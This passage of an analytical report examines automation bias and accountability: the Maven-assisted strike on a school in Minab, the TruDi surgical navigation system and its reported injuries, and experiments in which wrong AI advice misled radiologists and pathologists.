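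This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, in which staff waited for a warning that never came. But CNN did not identify the platform as Maven. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the old intelligence to two databases, the ageing Modernized Integrated Database and its intended replacement, MARS. The prompts may have appeared only in those databases. In that case, a senior officer could have dismissed a warning that people later in the process never saw, and they would have taken its absence as a good sign.

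The prompts also had a weakness, because they apparently warned that a record was old, not that it was wrong. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so there may have been a great many prompts. In an invented example where 600 of 1,000 targets carry a prompt and six of those 600 are civilian buildings, a commander who dismisses every prompt is right 99% of the time. The six civilian buildings may be full of people, but nothing in their prompts distinguishes them from targets whose records are old but still correct, such as a runway that has not moved since 2012.

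Analysts updated some records before the war, starting with mobile and more dangerous targets. This order made some sense because a missile launcher may move overnight, but a building can change its use, which matters just as much to the people inside. Planners could have checked fixed sites beside housing or roads sooner, or postponed strikes on those they had no time to check until later in the war. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the school building had to be destroyed on the first day.

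### A false belief shared by many people

Automation bias, which Klare's article discusses in connection with the strike, only partly describes what happened. In Skitka's flight simulator, a student saw a wrong automated instruction and a correct gauge, and followed the instruction. In Minab, nobody is known to have compared Maven's recommendation with a picture of the playground and then followed the recommendation. The error spread because people in different jobs each assumed that someone else, or the software, had checked the label.

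For those who relied on Maven to flag stale data, this was closest to an omission error. Whether it counts as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition depends on what information the person could check. An imagery specialist could have looked at recent pictures and recognised a school. A lawyer who received a file describing a naval facility may have had nothing in it to contradict that description, and a launch crew had even less information.

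Reviewers add much less protection when they share a source. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and each target passes five reviewers who each catch 40% of mistakes by looking at fresh evidence. If they work independently, about 8% of the mistakes get past all five (0.6 to the power of 5), which leaves one or two wrong targets. If all five consult the same outdated database, they will agree and all 20 will remain. Their agreement may also make the commander more confident. According to Berliner Zeitung, Bloomberg's sources found that people throughout the chain were very confident in the false assumption that the site still belonged to the IRGC.

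This calls for a different remedy from the ones that help a single operator. Training every officer to question Maven would achieve little if they could only check it against the same database. At least one reviewer has to start from separate evidence, such as a current image with the official label hidden, and write down what the place appears to be. Somebody also has to be responsible for moving a note like the analyst's into the main database. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures existed for this. According to the senator's letter, the Pentagon ignored the analyst's concerns. But if no one who could act on them received them, the failure was less deliberate, and replacing people would be less likely to prevent another.

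According to Klare, some officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". A former senior defence official made a similar point to the Washington Post, saying that the United States had been compiling targets for a possible war with Iran for decades and that the official would have been surprised if this one had not already been on a list.

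They are probably right about where the error came from. People classified the site and failed to update it, and an officer with a paper list could have bombed it too. Their conclusion that the software was therefore irrelevant is less convincing. According to Bloomberg, Maven let planners assemble a very large target list very quickly, and some of them believed it was checking the data as it did so. That belief may help explain why no one corrected an error made years earlier.

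The officials who played down AI's role also spoke less than two weeks after the strike. Investigators still had many questions then about who had failed to verify the data, according to The New York Times (2026). Bloomberg's sources spoke once the investigation was almost complete, so their evidence is better, but they are anonymous, and they named several causes without saying how much each one mattered. The haste came from an order to hit Iran with overwhelming force before it could respond, and it might have led to the same mistake with any software.

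### The civilian-harm team

The Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. These staff map the civilians around a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. About 200 people once did this work across the military, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about 90% of them, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one.

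No one from that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become a routine safeguard in recent years, but they were not compulsory, so planners could leave them out without breaking a rule.

It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, and Bloomberg's account does not settle the question, but a review would surely have improved the odds. Someone assigned to look for civilians has reason to check the surroundings of an IRGC base, and this school was visible in satellite images and online. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person 500 hours, or about three weeks of nonstop work, and would take ten people 50 hours each.

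Central Command later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, ProPublica reported, but an official quoted by The Intercept (2026) in August still described a team of one. The same staff also investigate civilian deaths after strikes. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation, into the Minab strike, from 13,629 munitions. Another official wondered how the command would work through hundreds of Iranian cases when its one specialist had not finished those from Yemen.

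A low number of investigations is therefore poor evidence that there were few mistakes. It also leaves planners without information they need about Maven, such as how many of the other targets rested on old records, and each strike that nobody investigates may look like a success.

### Who has answered for the strike

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. But in March President Donald Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles. In June he said that "mistakes are made" and "war is nasty", according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility and, as far as is known, has not disciplined anyone.

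A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. Central Command kept the findings, as Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, Central Command's leaders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Sources told Cohen that skipping this stage was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had told investigators, although these accounts could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

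A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved many layers of the military. That is plausible, given how many people handled the target. But one of Cohen's sources said the inquiry and the third stage could have run at the same time, and thought the Pentagon feared a repeat of an embarrassment in 2025. That year, a third-stage assessment by the DIA contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

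The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body to have published a finding of responsibility. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its repression of protesters.

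Soon after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission went beyond finding a breach of that duty and concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

CNN's account supports this more strongly than Bloomberg's. A commander who dismisses a prompt to verify an old record knows the record may be wrong, while an analyst who believes Maven has already checked it is unaware of that risk and is more likely to have been negligent than reckless. Both kinds of people may have handled the Minab file. The published evidence cannot show who knew what, so it is too early to assign individual blame, but senior officers who overrode warnings would be more to blame than staff who misunderstood the software.

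The mission's report is not legally binding, though prosecutors might use it in an international court. The mission blamed the state but had no power to convict anyone. The White House called the Human Rights Council unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

Members of Congress have pressed for the Pentagon's own report. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the complete report and a public version within a week, but neither effort succeeded.

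In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not released it. The investigators had submitted their findings by April, so fact-finding doesn't explain most of the delay, although nine months is not unusually long for a military inquiry. The British inquiry into the Tornado came out the year after the crash.

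The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate the administration. An attempt to impeach Hegseth failed the same month. KPBS's *Acting Navy Secretary hearing offers glimpse of military oversight targets* (2026) links support for the impeachment to his treatment of service members and does not mention the school. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, as it did in October.

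## Software and robots that guide surgical cuts

The planners of the Minab strike could have checked the school's label against a recent picture, but a surgeon working deep inside a patient's head often has less information. Navigation software marks the instrument's tip on a scan, and when the tip is outside the camera's view, the surgeon may have no other way to see it.

Surgical machines differ in how much judgement they leave to the surgeon. Navigation and overlay software are both decision-support systems. Navigation shows a position, and the surgeon decides what to do there. Overlay software also interprets the tissue, for example by colouring the parts it classifies as safe to cut. Most surgical robots in hospitals copy the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale, which leaves even more of the judgement to the surgeon than an overlay does. Autonomous robots, which choose and make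 their own cuts, have mostly been experimental for soft tissue.

Some products combine navigation with an overlay. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes TESSA, a system for keyhole joint surgery that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in July. Its AI builds a 3D model of the patient's anatomy from an earlier MRI or CT scan, and the system lays the model over the live video.

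### How software learns to colour tissue

GoNoGoNet, an early overlay model, was built for keyhole gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon has to cut the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder without injuring the main bile duct nearby. Madani and colleagues described the model in 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*.

Researchers took 2,627 still frames from videos of 290 operations in 37 countries. Experienced surgeons marked the areas on the frames where they thought cutting was safe or dangerous. A neural network then learned to label each pixel as the surgeons had. The software can colour the safe area green and the dangerous area red on new video.

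For safe areas, GoNoGoNet labelled 94% of pixels correctly, but its average overlap with expert markings was only 0.53. Accuracy is higher because it also counts the pixels that neither the expert nor the software marked. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, and the expert and the software each mark 100 as safe but agree on only 70. The software is wrong about 60 pixels, so its accuracy is 94%. The overlap is 0.54, because both marked 70 of the 130 pixels that either marked. GoNoGoNet did better on dangerous areas, with an overlap of 0.71.

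A low overlap isn't necessarily dangerous, because surgeons also disagree about where a safe area ends. A few wrong pixels at the edge matter much less than a green patch over the bile duct. Madani's team tested the model on recorded frames, so the results don't show whether it prevents injuries. But a surgeon using an overlay like this can at least see the tissue under the colour and disagree with the marking.

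### A robot that clips and cuts on its own

In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported in *SRT-H* that a robot had carried out part of a gallbladder removal without human help. Working on organs taken from dead pigs, it clipped and then cut the duct and the artery. According to TSN's *Повстання машин в операційній*, the procedure had 17 steps and the robot learned from 16,000 examples.

The robot's software has two levels. The upper level uses the camera images to select the next step, or a correction if the last movement went wrong, and outputs it as a short instruction in ordinary language. The lower level turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. The robot completed the procedure on all eight gallbladders in the test. It made mistakes, such as missing a grasp, but corrected them itself.

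Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. If the robot's true failure rate were 31%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, so the experiment shows that a robot can complete a long series of delicate steps, but not that it could safely operate on a living patient.

A hospital that used such a robot would presumably have a surgeon watch it and take over if necessary, which would be hard to do well. Volunteers in the 1993 flight experiment watched a steady machine well only when they had nothing else to do, so a surgeon might be able to supervise one robot but not three.

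### What machine learning added to TruDi

TruDi is a navigation system for surgery on the sinuses, the air-filled spaces around the nose. Acclarent launched it in 2018 and added machine learning in 2021. The sinuses lie close to the eyes and brain, and only thin bone separates the deepest ones from the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood.

According to an FDA document reproduced by Innolitics, the system's pad produces a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor in the instrument's tip, and the computer calculates the tip's position from that current. Before the operation, the surgical team uses a probe to line up the patient's face with the scan. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. The computer then shows the surgeon an icon of the tip on the scan and updates the icon ten times a second.

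TruDi's specified accuracy is 2 millimetres root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. If the errors were random in every direction, a system that just met this standard would show the tip more than 2 millimetres from its true position 39% of the time, and more than 4 millimetres away 0.7% of the time. In simulated operations, TruDi's average error was 1.2 millimetres.

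Acclarent (2021) announced two new functions. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and the brain on the CT scan, and the system warns the surgeon when an instrument comes near one. TruPath draws the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone. As the company described them, neither function calculates where the instrument is.

This matters because in most of the injury reports since then, the system allegedly showed the instrument in the wrong place. Machine learning could still contribute to an injury, because labelling errors can add to tracking errors. Suppose the surgeon sets a warning for 3 millimetres from the eye, but the screen shows the instrument 2 millimetres further away than it is. The warning then comes when the instrument is 1 millimetre from the eye. If TruSeg has also drawn the edge of the eye 1 millimetre too far back, the warning comes only when the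 instrument touches the eye.

A software update can also break something that used to work. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using one type of curette, a scraping instrument, with version 2.3.1 of the TruDi software until they installed a new version. The screen was showing the curette's tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists leaks of brain fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull among the possible harms. The recall covered 141 units.

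A software change made the display wrong, but the recall notice does not mention AI, and the programmers may have introduced the error in an unrelated part of the code.

Acclarent's announcement gave surgeons little reason for doubt. The company promised "reliable and efficient" guidance and quoted praise for the technology from a surgeon who was its paid consultant. Its president also spoke of TruDi's "consistent accuracy", a claim the company supported with a user manual from November 2018, almost three years before the new functions. The safety information at the end did warn that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the nervous system.

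### The reports before and after

In TruDi's first three years or so, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After Acclarent added AI to the device, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the reports, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In one case, a surgeon mistakenly punctured the base of a patient's skull.

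Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, cannot establish blame on their own and sometimes describe the same incident more than once.

The most important missing number is how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly ninefold. If surgeons used the system nine times as often, the risk in each operation may not have changed. Staff may also have become more likely to report problems, especially after the recall. The table uses invented growth figures to show how much these two unknowns matter.

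| Growth in operations | Growth in the chance that staff report a problem | Problems per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 times as many |
| 3 times | None | 3 times as many |
| 3 times | 3 times | No change |
| 5 times | 3 times | 40% fewer |

A change in reporting habits is less likely to explain the rise in injuries, since staff are probably more likely to report a stroke than a frozen screen. But there were few injuries. If the risk per operation and the number of operations per year had both stayed the same, the probability of an increase from one injury to ten by chance would be about 2%. If surgeons had doubled their use of TruDi and the risk per operation had stayed the same, the probability would be about 15%.

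Surgeons may also have begun to use the system for more dangerous operations. In January 2020 the FDA cleared a second version, which, according to another document on Innolitics, extended the approved uses from the sinuses to the base of the skull. Leaks of brain fluid are a known risk there with or without navigation. A simple comparison of operations with and without TruDi would be misleading, because surgeons tend to choose navigation for difficult cases.

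A better comparison would group similar operations by software version and by whether the surgeon had TruSeg and TruPath switched on. Acclarent and the hospitals might be able to assemble those figures, but nobody has published them.

Reports about other AI devices have the same weaknesses. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying the data. Medtronic has a stake in the result, but its response shows how much a count can change once someone examines the cases. Display problems can still matter, because a doctor who doesn't see an abnormal rhythm on the screen can miss it even if the device detected it.

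### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Two of the ten or more injured patients have sued. In June 2022, a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, operated on Erin Ralph, inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. According to her suit, TruDi misled the surgeon about the position of his instruments, and he injured a carotid artery. She had a stroke, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation in May 2023. One of her carotid arteries was also injured, and she had a stroke the same day.

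The same surgeon operated on both women, which makes it harder to separate the machine's part from the surgeon's or from the way his team set up the equipment. Acclarent also paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Fernihough alleges in her suit that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems before it added AI, but Reuters could not establish whether he did.

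Her suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. That figure means little without knowing what the company was measuring. GoNoGoNet's labels, for example, scored 94% on one measure and 0.53 on another. An 80% overlap with an expert's drawing might be quite good, but a system that warned surgeons of only 80% of dangerous approaches would be a poor safeguard.

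Ralph's lawyers did not know at first whom to blame. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), a June 2024 ruling by a state appeals court, describes three explanations they were considering. The surgeon might have been negligent, the people monitoring Ralph's nerves during the operation might have misread or failed to pass on a warning, or the navigation system might have been defective. Her lawyer told the trial court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly.

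Ralph's lawyer wanted to question Acclarent before deciding whether to sue it, partly to find out whether the AI was making "predictive guesses" about the anatomy. The appeals court refused because he had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company at that stage outweighed the burden on it. She then had to sue to look for evidence that the product was at fault, which is expensive for a patient who may turn out to have no case.

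Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. It says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The clearance document for the second version partly supports this, since it names Biosense Webster in Israel as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. But the FDA's recall notice lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer". Integra says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries.

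Investigators may struggle to reconstruct what the surgeon saw. The second version of TruDi could not archive patient data, according to the Innolitics document on the third version, which added that feature. The FDA cleared the third version in July 2023, two months after Fernihough's operation. The hospitals may still have screenshots or other records. But if nobody saved the instrument's path on the scan, it may be impossible to tell whether the screen was wrong or the surgeon misread it.

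Both cases were still largely about access to evidence in 2026. In February, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had told the parties in what appears to be Fernihough's case to settle a dispute over evidence themselves. On 21 September, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of blacked-out parts of documents, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). This was presumably in Ralph's case, since the court covers Dallas, where she sued. Neither decision was a finding that TruDi caused an injury.

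Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record which software version they used, what it displayed and how the medical team responded. This seems a modest requirement for a navigation system. Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades, and a position updated ten times a second takes up very little storage.

### How AI devices reach the market

Most AI medical devices reach the American market without the tests on patients that new drugs must undergo. Their makers instead show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which need not contain any AI. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022.

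TruDi followed this route. The FDA compared the second version with an earlier Acclarent system and a competitor's product, and the third version with the second. The third needed no clinical data, and Acclarent tested it against a precise robot and in simulated operations. According to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, the third version was a "Special" submission, a shorter procedure for changes to a company's own product, and the FDA decided in 28 days. The summary lists improvements in how the system labels anatomy and displays routes, but does not mention machine learning.

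Comparing each version with the last one makes sense when little has changed, since a clinical trial for a new touchpad would be wasteful. But small changes can accumulate. In simulated operations, the average error was 0.63 millimetres for Acclarent's original system, 1.1 for the second version of TruDi and 1.2 for the third. The tests may not have been identical, and all three results are well within the 2-millimetre specification and better than the competitor's 1.79. Still, nobody had to justify the whole increase at once. NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals in a similar way.

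Bench tests also don't involve surgeons, so they can show that an icon is in the right place but not whether surgeons look less carefully at the patient once the system warns them about nearby structures. Finding that out would require a study of surgeons, even if the device had barely changed.

TESSA took a different route, de novo classification, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with no suitable predecessor. Once the FDA has classified such a device, other companies can cite it as the predecessor in their own comparisons, so the quality of the first review affects more than one product.

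Recalls give some idea of how well the system works. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found that 60 of the authorised AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. Reuters reports that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

This suggests that companies are selling some AI devices before finding the obvious faults. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices are new. A device that has been on sale for 18 months cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year, so early recalls make up a larger share of the total. A recall can also mean that a company is looking for faults and correcting them. Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters matched to devices on the FDA's AI list, at least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may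 concern ordinary faults such as broken parts.

The FDA may also have become less able to examine AI closely. At the start of 2025, one of its units had about 40 scientists who tried to make devices' AI models fail and checked whether their performance got worse over time. About 15 were laid off or chose to leave after the Trump administration began cutting staff. Two former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

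### What a surgeon can check

A sinus surgeon usually has an endoscope, a thin camera that shows the inside of the nose, as well as the navigation screen. The simplest way to check the navigation is to touch something recognisable, such as a bony ridge, and see whether the instrument's icon appears at the same place on the scan. The surgeon can also feel whether the instrument has met bone. In sinuses near the surface, a light at the tip of the instrument will shine through the skin and show where the tip is.

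These checks are little use once the tip is deep and out of the camera's view. A successful landmark check also shows only that the display was right at that place and time. If the forehead tracker slips afterwards, the icon will drift but look just as precise. The fault that led to the 2023 recall made the display wrong only for certain curettes, so a surgeon who checked the landmarks with the standard probe and then picked up one of those curettes would have missed it.

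Whether trusting a wrong screen counts as automation bias, in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, depends on what contrary evidence the surgeon had. If the endoscope showed unfamiliar tissue and the surgeon carried on because the screen looked fine, that would be automation bias. If the tip was hidden and the landmarks had matched a minute earlier, the surgeon would be closer to the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had nothing to contradict the computer. The remark that Ralph's surgeon "had no idea" where he was fits both cases.

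Warnings such as TruSeg's also create a risk of omission errors. A surgeon who has learned to expect a warning near the brain may take its absence to mean that the brain is not near. Skitka's students often made this mistake in the flight simulator, but surgeons have far more training and reason to be careful, so the students' error rates can't be applied to them.

In a 2013 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, 32 surgeons steered an endoscope to a target inside a cadaver's nose. Some saw ordinary video, and others saw the video with the outlines of the anatomy drawn over it. A screw and signs of a serious complication were near the target, and nobody had told the surgeons to expect either. Twelve of the 17 surgeons with ordinary video noticed at least one of them, compared with only one of the 15 who had the outlines.

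The outlines also made surgeons more accurate. Those who had them came within about 2 millimetres of the target, compared with about 4 for the others. But the same display made surgeons much worse at noticing anything else, probably because they were looking at the lines. A hospital that measured only accuracy would have found a clear improvement and missed this problem.

The outlines in that experiment were correct, so it doesn't show how often surgeons follow a wrong display. No well-known controlled study has tested this by deliberately giving surgeons a false instrument position. Researchers could do so safely on cadavers or printed skull models by moving the instrument's icon 3 or 4 millimetres in a small share of trials and recording who noticed and how. They would also need trials in which the icon was correct but looked odd, to measure how often surgeons wrongly rejected it. A surgeon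 who distrusts a correct display may stop too early and leave diseased tissue behind, or continue by feel and injure an artery that the display showed in the right place.

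## Doctors reading images with AI: wrong advice and lost skill

Researchers can test the effect of wrong AI advice more easily on doctors who read medical images than on surgeons. They can show many doctors the same mammogram, with and without AI, and compare their answers with biopsy results or years of follow-up. The AI usually marks suspicious areas or proposes a rating, and the doctor decides what to report.

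### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

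| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, as a group, misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Anyone who copied every suggestion in the set of 40 would have scored 70%. If the averages in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%.

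These figures are a poor guide to how often wrong advice misleads radiologists at work. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set, far more often than a hospital should tolerate. The study also used no real AI, so the researchers chose which images got wrong suggestions. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and a person may find those errors harder or easier to catch.

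The radiologists also didn't read the same mammograms without a suggestion, so some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with the advice. A wrong category doesn't always harm the patient. A woman usually just returns for her next routine screening whether her mammogram is put in category 1 (normal) or category 2 (a harmless finding).

### Cancers that a commercial AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme to judge 60 mammograms, first alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 mammograms of healthy women on which it had marked something suspicious.

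The median reader found 71% of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only 39% with the AI. The extra misses look like omission errors.

Readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 healthy women when working alone and 39% with the AI, even though it had wrongly marked all of them. Simple deference to the AI would predict the opposite. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which showed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

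Another possibility is that readers became more reluctant to recall women for further tests in the second round. They would then detect fewer cancers and clear a larger share of healthy women, whatever the AI had marked. The unaided readers had wanted to recall nearly four in five of these healthy women, so there was plenty of room for recalls to fall.

The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that, on cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this explains why detection fell. But a 6% reduction seems too small to account for most of the fall. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

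Taib's team recommends that manufacturers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. The simplest way to do this would be to mark more areas, but median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### Advice before or after a first reading

Another experiment led by Pesapane, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, tested whether the order of reading matters. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

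When radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they read the mammogram first, they gave up a correct answer for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

The two figures are similar but count different things, so they don't show how much the first reading that the researchers recommend protects against wrong advice. Some radiologists who agreed with wrong advice at the start would have made the same mistake alone. When radiologists read the image before seeing the advice, only those whose first answer was right could be misled. If 86% of first answers were right, as in the unaided readings of the unaltered cases, the advice overturned 39% of about 155 right answers. A first reading is still useful because it lets a hospital see when the AI changed someone's mind.

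The heatmaps cut both rates by about half, to 18% and 17%. This is more encouraging than the result of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which a richer display only made people more compliant. But the heatmaps came in the last round, when the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice. The improvement was also smaller in the study's adjusted analysis, where heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice by 44%, compared with 62% when calculated from the raw counts.

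The altered advice may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. If the researchers changed the category but left the heatmap as the AI had produced it, the two could contradict each other. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support the mistake. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

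### Comparing the percentages

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11% on this measure.

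That doesn't mean pathologists are ten times better at resisting wrong advice than inexperienced radiologists. In an invented example, a doctor reads 100 images and gets wrong advice on 30. The doctor's first readings were right for 24 of those 30, but the doctor changes seven of the 24 to match the advice. The readings of the other six images were wrong at first and stay wrong.

| What a researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
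|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overturned, as a share of all images | 7 ÷ 100 | 7% |
| The same, as a share of images with wrong advice | 7 ÷ 30 | 23% |
| The same, as a share of correct judgements that met wrong advice | 7 ÷ 24 | 29% |
| All wrong final answers, as a share of images with wrong advice | 13 ÷ 30 | 43% |

The pathology figure appears to belong in the first row. Pesapane's 34% belongs in the second, and the 80% error rate for inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study belongs in the fourth. The tasks also differed, but the choice of denominator alone can make the same behaviour look harmless or alarming.

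Time pressure did not make the pathologists give up correct judgements more often, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates ended up further from the truth. They relied more on the AI when time was short, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people give too much weight to a number they have seen. But the experts may have been using the advice sensibly. An expert who estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has averaged two opinions, which is reasonable if both are about equally reliable. The researchers acknowledge that giving independent, well-intentioned advice half the weight would generally be rational, and that people usually give it only about 30%.

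Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency between one week's estimate and another's.

Experiments that use many images with tumours and plant errors in the AI's advice can't show how many patients are harmed by wrong advice in practice. The advice is wrong more often than usual, but doctors may also be more alert than usual. Only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people are more likely to miss a case when the disease is rarer.

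### Colonoscopy without AI after months with it

Doctors who use AI can also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happened at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

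The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers could therefore compare unaided procedures from the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

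The fall was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

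Chance may also have played a part. The clinic that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. A clinic that has just had an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

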